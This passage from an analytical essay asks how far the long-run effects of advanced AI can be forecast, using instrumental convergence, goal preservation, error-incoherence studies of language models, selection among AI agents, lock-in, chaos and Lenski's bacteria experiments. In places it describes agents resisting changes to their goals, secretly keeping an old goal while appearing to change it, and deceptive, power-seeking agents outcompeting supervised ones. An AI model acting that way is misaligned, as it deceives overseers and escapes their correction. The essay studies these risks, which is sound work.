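Sia also tends to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and later choose freely between two prizes, or change them to desires that would make her choose the first prize. Keeping them gets her whichever of two results she now values more, while changing them gets her a single fixed result. If the values she now places on the three results all come from the same distribution, keeping her desires gives the better result two times in three.

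Finally, she tends to choose options that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first day's prize has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so she has a 90% chance of waiting.

Gallow finds no such general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Sia can want more choices without wanting to survive. If she could either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and would face another choice after each round she survived, she would be more likely to play, because more of her possible plans involve playing. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, since she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards.

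But none of these decisions includes an action like raising money or building better tools, which agents take to make their later actions work better. A critic can therefore object that Gallow hasn't tested the means people disagree about. His result about pairs doesn't answer this objection. Suppose Sia has 100 complete plans, all of which leave the same amount to chance, and 90 of them start with raising money. For any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either, and each plan has a 1% chance of being her favourite, but there is a 90% chance that her favourite starts with raising money.

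I think this objection is largely right, and Gallow's own finding about later choices supports it. People still dispute how many of the plans open to a real superintelligence involve getting money, tools or power, and whether those plans also leave more to chance, which would count against them. Gallow doesn't claim to know which decisions such an agent would face. His third condition is also unrealistic, because we can usually infer a lot about the numbers for similar worlds from the number for one. For example, someone who would love a week in Rome would probably also enjoy one with slightly worse weather.

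### How much is enough?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes a different criticism. The argument for convergence is that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal, and he asks what "promotes" means. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but that definition is incomplete without a baseline for comparison.

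Sharadin concludes that whenever we say an action promotes a goal, we should name the alternative action we are comparing it with. The alternative can't always be doing nothing, because then doing nothing could never promote a goal. Yet a job applicant who will be hired only if he doesn't pester the department can promote his goal by doing nothing. Nor can we always compare an action with not doing it. Suppose the applicant will get the job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and would email the dean if he didn't email the head. Emailing the head guarantees him the job, but doesn't make the job any more likely than it would otherwise have been.

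The argument for convergence is very plausible if it claims only that acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. But this would make an agent dangerous only if those were its only choices. To be alarming, the argument must claim that acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal, which Sharadin thinks is false. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

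Bostrom had already considered modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing it cared about. By this reasoning, a million dollars might slightly improve the chance of getting the gum, for instance by paying for a second shopper in case the first one fails.

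So the disagreement is mostly about what the agent must give up for extra certainty. If it gives up nothing, even a modest goal can lead to unlimited acquisition, but if it must give up time, effort or something else it wants, a tiny improvement may not be worth it. Sharadin thinks such reasons for acquiring extreme resources are probably very weak even where they exist. An argument that applies to almost any goal can't establish whether the agent can get enough of what it wants, or how it weighs tiny gains against what it must give up for them. A forecaster needs to know both, though she may not need to know the whole goal.

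### Keeping the goal

Bostrom also uses a convergence argument to explain why we should expect an agent's goals to stay fixed. An agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent that change. The IEET essay compares this to smokers who set up incentives for their future selves to stick to a plan to quit. The argument applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will change its subgoals whenever it learns something useful, just as the friend would change his route if he heard that a road was closed.

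Even so, Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- Others can see its goals and would trust it more if they were different. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will make deals with it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
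- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory or processing and will almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

People change their goals in similar ways. Someone deciding to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

The IEET essay doubts that it makes sense for an agent to change its goal to win someone's trust, because the agent could secretly keep its old goal and only appear to have changed it. (This would be harder if others could inspect its goals directly, which is the case Bostrom has in mind.) The essay also points out that Bostrom relies on stable final goals elsewhere in his case for worrying about superintelligence. If agents can change their goals this easily, that case becomes weaker, as does any forecast based on an agent's goals.

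Gallow calls keeping one's desires the most plausible item on the list, but in his simple example the agent, Sia, keeps hers only two times in three. That is far below the 99.75% confidence a forecaster would need in each premise to match the predictability of a lopsided chess game. The example assumes we know nothing about Sia's desires, so a forecaster who knew more could be more confident.

All this concerns an agent that decides whether to change its own goal. Developers can also change an AI's goal by retraining it, whatever the AI would have chosen. In an intelligence explosion, the goal also has to survive every handover from one generation of AI to the next. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survives ten in a row is about 90%. For a 99.75% chance over ten handovers, each would need a chance of about 99.975%.

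### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The argument so far has assumed that the agent's behaviour follows a goal. Hägele and colleagues tested something close to this in language models. They examined whether a model that does something other than what its users want is consistently aiming at the wrong thing or does something different each time.

They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

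Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance measures how much the individual results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

The measure runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from inconsistency. For programming tasks, each automatic test was scored 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times, and we look at three of the tests.

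| Attempts that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Uncertainty about the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 bits |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |

For the three tests together, the variance adds up to 0.34 and the error to 1.60, so the error-incoherence is about 0.21.

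A model with high error-incoherence can still be easy to predict, because the measure describes the model's mistakes, however rare they are. Code that passes a test 27 times out of 30 has the highest error-incoherence in the table, but its next result is easier to predict than that of code that passes half the time. When two sets of results have about the same accuracy, though, higher error-incoherence suggests less predictability.

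Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 samples per question. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), along with the programming problems in SWE-bench and questions about AI safety, such as how a model feels about being switched off. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that uses probabilities.

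On all these tasks, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each GPQA question at that question's median amount of reasoning, and did the same for actions in SWE-bench. The two groups had similar accuracy, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest in the data, Sonnet 4 switched in almost every sample between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

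Telling models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the increase seen in attempts that happened to run long.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, because bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. This trend was noisy, and Llama 3 was an exception in a comparison of three model families on MMLU.

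A small experiment shows how a model can learn a goal without becoming good at pursuing it. Researchers trained models of between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but again their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

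This variance weakens the airport argument because it affects the results as well as the steps. A model whose answers or test results vary between attempts is like a friend who sometimes drives to the airport and sometimes to the zoo. Knowing that he wants to go to the airport is then much less useful for predicting where he will end up.

An agent could also notice its mistakes and correct them. Variance builds up over a long task if nothing corrects it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers on GPQA divided the variance by roughly the number of answers, so ten answers would leave about a tenth of it. The bias didn't change. Averaging isn't practical for actions that can't be undone, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help too. A takeoff in which AI systems check one another's work might therefore be more consistent than any single system.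 Its remaining errors would then be mostly bias, and more predictable to anyone who knew what the bias was.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. I would be cautious about extending this to a superintelligence. They could only measure errors on tasks where they knew the right answer, so their method can't detect a hidden goal. They also believe that the training behind their tasks rewarded roughly the right things. Where training rewards something other than the intended goal, they worry that this mismatch would cause most of the remaining error as models improve and other errors shrink, so the models would consistently pursue the wrong goal. The study's main models also all date from 2025 and have since been superseded, and its programming attempts lasted at most an hour.

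### Do preferences become more consistent?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives more support to the idea that capable models have stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to explain the choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. If a model prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A, no such function can fit all its choices. The functions fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

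If this holds up, a forecaster might be able to measure an AI's preferences instead of guessing them from its design. But a forced choice produces an answer whether or not the model has a preference. A model without one might pick whichever option comes first, and the researcher then has to decide whether to count this as indifference or inconsistency. Answers about imaginary outcomes may also be poor evidence of how the model behaves on real tasks.

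The findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who also saw larger models become more consistent on easy questions. But choosing between two outcomes takes one short answer, while bringing an outcome about can take thousands of actions. A model could rank outcomes in the same order every time and still produce a different outcome each time it worked on a long project. Before basing a forecast on the ranking, we would want evidence that it predicts the results of long projects.

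## Whether one agent's steering prevails

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal, and knows that it will stay fixed, can still be wrong about the outcome, because obstacles or a rival may stop the agent. A small model separates how much the agent's skill adds to a forecast from how much knowing its goal adds.

### A drifting quantity and a steered one

Suppose a quantity starts at 0 and receives an independent random shock at every step, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If nothing steers the quantity, it follows a random walk, and after t steps the forecaster's uncertainty has a variance of t.

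Now suppose an agent wants to bring the quantity to a goal g. At each step it closes a tenth of the remaining distance, and then the next shock arrives:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 × (g − x(t)) + shock

The forecaster has only a rough idea of g. If her uncertainty about the goal has variance V, her uncertainty about the quantity has variance

V × (1 − 0.9^t)² + (1 − 0.81^t) / 0.19

The first term grows from 0 towards V as the agent moves the quantity towards a value she doesn't know exactly. The second term, which comes from the shocks, never exceeds about 5.3 because the agent keeps undoing old shocks while new ones arrive.

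| Steps | Variance with no steering | Variance with steering, goal known (V = 0) | Variance with steering, goal uncertain (V = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 47 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 105 |
| 400 | 400 | 5.3 | 105 |

A forecaster who knows the goal predicts the steered quantity better than the random walk from the second step onwards. If she is uncertain about the goal, with V = 100, she predicts it worse for the first 105 steps, because the random walk stays near its starting point while the agent moves the quantity somewhere she couldn't name in advance. After 400 steps, the steered quantity has an advantage of only about 1 bit if all the uncertainties follow bell curves, compared with about 3 bits if she knew the goal. Steering therefore helps prediction at long horizons, and only to the extent that the forecaster knows the goal.

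A simple measure of the agent's competence is the share of the distance to its target that it closes at each step. An agent that closed the whole distance every time would reduce the variance from the shocks to 1, but with V = 100 the total variance would only fall from 105 to 101. In the short run, greater competence makes the quantity harder to predict. After one step, the variance is 2 with the slow agent and 101 with the perfect one, which has already moved the quantity to its target.

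The model leaves out rivals, and its shocks add up without ever growing. Both omissions flatter the agent.

### Why a local power can't stop selection

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that only a singleton could control evolution. He imagines a world of uploads, human minds running as computer programs, which can copy themselves almost instantly. Some hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules and give up love, jokes and holidays, perhaps even consciousness, because these take up time. If that makes them more productive, they multiply and come to outnumber the uploads who would rather keep doing their own thinking.

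A country could try to prevent this by taxing the outsourcers and subsidising everyone else. But the policy reduces output, so countries without it grow faster, and selection continues among countries after it has stopped among individuals. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and the one with the tax grows by 2.5% a year while the other grows by 3%. After a century, the country with the tax has 38% of their combined wealth. After five centuries it has 8%, and after a thousand years less than 1%.

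In this example the taxing country gets richer every year, and only its share shrinks. Bostrom distinguishes this from dying out. He thinks strict property rights might protect what the losers already own, but he doubts they could keep it forever against much more powerful neighbours.

A singleton would escape the problem because it has no outside competitors, so no higher-level selection could act against its policies. It would also have to stop challengers from arising inside it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

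He thinks people couldn't prevent the ruthless variants from arising in the first place. Error-correcting codes might eliminate copying mistakes, but new traits would also come from learning and new combinations of modules. Besides, some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and work without days off.

Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution will go this way by default or that it won't, and he warns that a singleton could turn into a permanent global tyranny. He argues only that if the things people value make them less competitive, and if competition continues, then a forecaster can't learn much about the distant future from any single country's goals.

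### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary, since people may set it up on purpose, as they do with elections.

His historical example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change if asked. An observer at the start might have predicted it better by knowing how many people a field could feed than by knowing everyone's goals, which would have given little reason to expect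 it.

Assadi thinks that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If nothing else could prevent it, this gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

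Someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, must accept a probability of at least 12.5%. To get the bound below 1%, she would have to give each condition nearly 80%. These figures assume that people don't go extinct or lose control to AI first. They are only lower bounds because a world government might not use its power to choose a future, or might not know how.

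Each of the conditions is hard to confirm or rule out. No government has ever ruled the whole world, but a sudden acceleration in growth could help one country do so. Assadi notes that Britain grew from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% during the industrial revolution. A similar jump today could take China or the United States from 15% to nearly all of the world economy, unless other countries accelerated at about the same time.

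Coordination sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along by one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. But coordination gets harder when an agreement makes one side stronger. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of some disputed land. Nothing then stops that country from using the strength it gained from the land to demand the rest.

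AI systems might solve this by showing each other their code to prove that they will keep their promises. Assadi is sceptical, because a system built like today's might understand its own workings little better than we understand our brains. He also describes a 2015 programming contest to write software that appeared to check that countries were dismantling real warheads but secretly passed fakes. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material.

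A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors. The sea protected the people of the Andaman Islands in this way until others could reach them by ship. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may similarly protect groups of galaxies from each other. Some writers argue that an agent who cares about the distant future could compete as ruthlessly as everyone else until it was safe, and only then pursue what it really values. If they are right, we could predict the final outcome from the agent's original goal, though not its behaviour before then. But the agent would have to survive a very long competition with its goal unchanged.

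### Selection among AI systems

Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi uses this as an example of how weakly competition seems to constrain modern societies. One explanation he offers is that technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to outcompete the others before conditions change again.

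AI could speed up selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection depends on the number of generations, and that many generations of AI could pass in minutes. But in a takeoff, technology would also change faster than it does now. The effect of selection would depend on how many generations pass between changes in what competition rewards, and nobody knows that number.

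Hendrycks expects companies to adopt whichever AI agents work best. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes outperform the first. Companies copy the successful agents and give them more freedom, while companies that insist on careful supervision fall behind. He thinks the most influential agents will, over time, be deceptive and power-seeking, even if nobody designed them that way and some developers built kinder ones.

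He says this prediction doesn't depend on knowing how future AI will work. People predicted eclipses before they understood gravity and worked out evolution before they knew about DNA. He thinks we can likewise predict the traits of AI agents from the competition that selects them.

Hendrycks's argument is weakest on the question of who does the selecting. Wolves became sheepdogs because shepherds decided which animals would breed, not because they outcompeted other wolves in the forest. Customers and regulators may likewise decide which AI systems companies copy. If a company loses more business when its agent breaks the law than it gains from the extra options lawbreaking gives the agent, selection will favour law-abiding agents. Hendrycks accepts that institutions can change the incentives, and he recommends several that might. His prediction applies when buyers can't tell an honest agent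 from a dishonest one that hasn't been caught, or when competition is too fierce for them to care.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar outcome without assuming that any AI seeks power. Nobody plans the world's coffee supply, yet a customer in a rich city can safely predict that she will be able to buy a cup tomorrow. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas produce the coffee to earn money, and people spend their earnings on things such as coffee. The economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their labour and spending. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

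Companies and states serve people partly because they need their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, that reason disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up with almost no influence even while GDP grows quickly.

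*Gradual Disempowerment* supports a forecast about who loses influence, but gives little basis for forecasting what the economy will then produce. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption. This assumption matters because if AI systems stopped improving while they still needed people for a tenth of the work, that tenth would become the bottleneck, and the people who did it might have a strong bargaining position.

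### Does competition make the outcome harder to foresee?

Predictability depends on how the competition between agents ends. If a second, equally strong agent steers the quantity on the number line toward its own goal, the quantity settles around the midpoint between the two goals. If the forecaster's uncertainty about each goal has a variance of 100, and the goals are independent, her uncertainty about the midpoint has a variance of 50. The shocks raise this to about 53, roughly half the variance with one agent. With ten such agents it falls to about 11, for the same reason that the average of ten dice is easier to predict than a single die.

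Now suppose the rivals can't compromise and the winner gets everything. The forecaster knows that one agent wants +10 and the other wants −10, and she thinks each is equally likely to win. Given what she knows, the result has a variance of about 105. Although she knows both goals exactly, she can predict the result no better than when she faced one agent whose goal she could only guess.

Markets often work like the first case, because many buyers and sellers each move a price a little. A race to superintelligence works like the second if the first country or company to reach it can dominate the rest. People who disagree about whether a competitive takeoff would be predictable may be imagining different outcomes.

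Selection can also replace the competitors' goals altogether. After enough generations, the survivors are the agents whose goals help them survive. A forecaster then needs to know what competition rewards rather than what the original agents wanted. This helps if the original goals were hard to discover. But experiments on evolution show that what competition rewards is also hard to discover, and it changes when the technology does.

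For very coarse forecasts, it may not matter which process is at work. Instrumental convergence suggests that an intelligent agent will gather resources because it sees that they are useful. Selection suggests that the agents that survive will be those that gathered resources, whether or not they saw that resources were useful. A forecaster who isn't sure whether one agent or many will shape the future can therefore predict resource gathering in both cases, but she can't predict from either argument what the resources will be for. Gallow's doubts about convergence don't affect the argument from selection, though that argument has its own weak points.

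### Locking in a goal

If one agent wins and its goal never changes, the forecaster's uncertainty stops growing. In the model, the variance is about 105 after 400 steps and still about 105 after 4 million steps, when the variance of the random walk is 4 million.

According to *what is lock in*, a post that compares several definitions, the physicist Jess Riedel roughly defines values as locked in if a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and they don't change over time. AGI here means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that such lock-in could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They mainly argue that it is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. Their argument needs four premises.

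**Someone can store the values without losing any detail.** Digital copies can be compared and repaired, whereas books burn and people lose something whenever they write an idea down. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any century, a single copy has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years and practically none of surviving a million. If someone keeps seven copies and, at the end of each century, replaces any that disagree with the majority, the chance that the majority ever becomes corrupted in a million years is only about 0.3%. The premise therefore looks safe, although this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which would be false if a saboteur had access to all seven.

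**AI systems can pursue those values faithfully.** Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. As Assadi points out, AGI systems needn't age, and their owners could reset any that had drifted. But developers can't yet reliably give AI systems the intended values, and if they fail, they may lock in a goal that nobody chose. When new situations raise questions that the founders never considered, a later system might consult stored digital copies of the founders, if such copies are possible.

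Finnveden and his co-authors assume that **nobody can overthrow the institution**, because a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. Such an institution would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and this premise has the least historical support. An institution with serious competitors would have to keep up with them, which could force it to compromise on its values.

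**No natural disaster destroys it.** An institution that spreads its computers over many places can survive losing some of them. To survive for millions of years, it would probably need to settle other planets and keep control of very distant settlers. Bostrom suggested designing every settler to have a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on.

If all four hold, lock-in would make the distant future far more predictable to someone living just after it began. It would help a forecaster today much less, because she has to guess which values will win and whether any will. In the model, her uncertainty about the distant future stays above V, however skilled the agent is. A government that lasted a million years and then broke up would, as Assadi says, have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life.

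### Pinball and feedback

Even an agent with no rivals has to deal with parts of the physical world that nobody can predict. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts calculates how quickly a ball's path becomes unpredictable as it bounces between disks. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5^12), from the width of an atom to the width of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody can predict its path for more than 12 bounces.

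Intelligence makes little difference to this limit. If someone could measure the ball a million times more precisely, they could predict only about eight more bounces. Pinball and the weather are both chaotic systems.

An agent can control a chaotic system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. Chaos limits how far ahead the agent can predict from a single measurement, but an agent that keeps measuring only has to predict as far as its next correction.

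Suppose that the agent wants the ball to follow a certain path. Just before each bounce, it removes a share k of the ball's deviation from that path, and the bounce then multiplies what remains by 5. From one bounce to the next, the deviation changes by a factor of

5 × (1 − k)

The agent in the earlier model closed a tenth of the distance at each step. Here, that correction would leave errors growing by a factor of 4.5 per bounce, so an error the size of an atom would reach the size of a disk in about 13 bounces instead of 12. An agent that removes nine tenths of the deviation halves the error at each bounce, and can keep the ball near the path for as long as it goes on correcting. Errors shrink only if k, the fraction of the deviation removed at each bounce, is above 0.8. Below that, the agent only slows their growth.

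A person can keep a broom balanced upright on one hand by moving the hand quickly, even though nobody can say which way the broom would eventually have fallen. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold many chaotic systems on a regular path that they would otherwise soon leave.

Steering works only if the agent can see what is happening in time and push hard enough. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce, information that arrives three bounces late has errors 125 times as large. Forecasters measure the weather constantly, but nobody has a practical way of steering it. People are even harder to steer, because they may notice and resist.

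When control works, a spectator who knows the intended path can predict where the ball will be after a thousand bounces. She can't predict the corrections, because they depend on deviations too small for her to see. Chaos therefore limits forecasts based on an agent's goal less than it first appears to, provided that the agent keeps correcting. An agent that acts only once faces the same 12-bounce limit on prediction as everyone else.

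How competent an AI could become at this is disputed. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lists four ways for an agent to improve its predictions: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions and getting better data. He argues that the agent can't get very far by rewriting its own program, because accuracy has an upper limit, speed depends on the hardware, and the agent can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without learning something about the world. Better data and hardware have to come from outside, and they may get harder to find. This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI could become all-powerful just by thinking, but it is weaker when the AI can buy computers and run experiments.

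Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that noise and the cost of measurement limit prediction, but sees no reason to think people are already close to those limits. He also discusses research finding that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become good at their jobs, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts tend not to. Much of the difference comes from feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of task every day and soon finds out whether she was right.

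If the same holds for AI, a forecaster has more reason to trust an agent's competence in some fields than in others. Software tests can return results in seconds, so an AI trying to make a program faster will probably succeed, but an AI trying to change how a country votes may have to wait years to learn whether its efforts are working.

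## How far evolution can be predicted

Natural selection is the main example of a blind process, and biologists disagree about how predictable it is. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit about 500 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought that any replay would go radically differently.

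*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) explains Gould's reasons. The Burgess animals had a much wider range of body plans than animals have today, and all of them worked. Gould accepted that selection keeps evolution within broad channels, but thought that chance events determine the details. According to *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, he compared mass extinctions to lotteries because he saw no obvious superiority in the survivors. If a small creature called *Pikaia* had died out, there might have been no vertebrates.

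Simon Conway Morris, whose research on the Burgess fossils Gould had used, disagreed with him. He pointed to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. His essay *Evolution* notes that bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, independently evolved the motor that drives their whip-like tails. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* describes his view that life offers a finite set of niches and engineering has a finite set of solutions, so evolution always arrives at similar results, whatever path it takes.

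Gould and Conway Morris were partly predicting at different levels of detail. Someone could agree with Gould that a replay of evolution might produce no vertebrates, and with Conway Morris that it would produce something that swims and has eyes.

The starting point can matter even when evolution converges. Blount describes how *Anolis* lizards evolved similar body types on island after island, while day geckos on comparable islands in the Indian Ocean evolved a different set. In a computer experiment by Yedid and Bell, digital organisms with no evolutionary history reached many different end states in a very simple environment, but became more constrained as they accumulated history. A lineage's past can therefore make its future easier to predict, if the forecaster knows that past.

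### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski began replaying evolution on a small scale by starting twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, identical apart from a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations and can revive it to compete against its own descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of two competitors' growth rates when they share a flask.

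Fitness rose in steps for the first 2,000 generations or so, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains, because the early beneficial mutations had large effects. After that, progress slowed. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations:

Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

Here w is the average fitness relative to the ancestor, and t is the number of generations. The hyperbolic curve stays below about 1.70. The power law has no upper limit, but it reaches only about 2.25 after a million generations. When the researchers fitted both curves to just the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbolic curve's predictions were consistently too low.

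Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015).

| Generations | Observed gain in fitness | Power law | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Only the last 10,000 generations were beyond the data used to fit the curves. The power law underestimated the gain there too, but it was much closer than its rival. This is a good forecast for about four years, and making it doesn't require understanding the mechanism. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowing curve alone hardly distinguishes between competing explanations for the slowdown. In *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict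 fitness* (2018), Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito report that a power-law model also correctly predicts adaptation in several other species and conditions.

The forecast is less accurate for a single population. Two populations typically differed in fitness by several per cent, partly because three of the nine had evolved much higher mutation rates and improved faster. The least fit population also gained the least, although a forecaster would have expected it to catch up, given the usual pattern of diminishing returns.

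The genes that will mutate are easier to predict than the exact mutations. All twelve populations lost the ability to grow on the sugar ribose, and at least three genes changed in every one. After watching a few populations, a biologist could make a decent guess about which genes would change in the next. But she would usually be wrong about the exact mutation, because very few were identical across populations at the level of DNA, even in the same gene. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a similar difference in viruses, whose history affected their genes but not their traits.

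### An unused food supply

Each fresh flask has always contained about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't get it into the cell. For over 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to do so, although each had gone through billions of mutations, far more than the number of letters in its genome.

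Then one population evolved the ability to use citrate. Citrate users made up about 0.5% of it at generation 31,500 and 19% at generation 32,500, fell to about 1% at generation 33,000, and soon afterwards took over. The population grew several-fold. Even if Lenski had known in 1988 that exactly one flask would produce citrate users, he would still have had about 3.6 bits of uncertainty about which of the twelve it would be.

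The fitness curve didn't help predict this. Lenski and colleagues had to leave this population out of their 2015 test because the usual competitions don't give a meaningful measure of fitness for bacteria that eat citrate. The curve's good record therefore comes only from populations in which nothing so unusual happened.

Citrate use might have required a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on mutations the population had already acquired. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by thawing bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. Bacteria from every generation should have been equally likely to produce citrate users if the mutation was merely rare, but later generations should have been more likely to if it depended on earlier mutations.

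In one experiment, they let 72 populations evolve for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In two others, they spread bacteria on plates that offered citrate as food and waited six to eight weeks. The counts, grouped by the age of the bacteria that started each culture, are in Blount's dissertation:

| Experiment | Cultures from before generation 20,000 | New citrate users | Cultures from generation 20,000 or later | New citrate users |
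|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Plates, smaller test | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| Plates, larger test | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

The larger plate test is inconclusive on its own, since chance would produce a pattern like this about 8% of the time. The three tests together make the rare-mutation explanation very hard to believe, because if it were true, results like these would occur less than once in 10,000 times. But only 17 of 2,360 cultures of the later bacteria produced citrate users, so even a forecaster who knew which populations had the right history would have predicted that any given one would not produce them.

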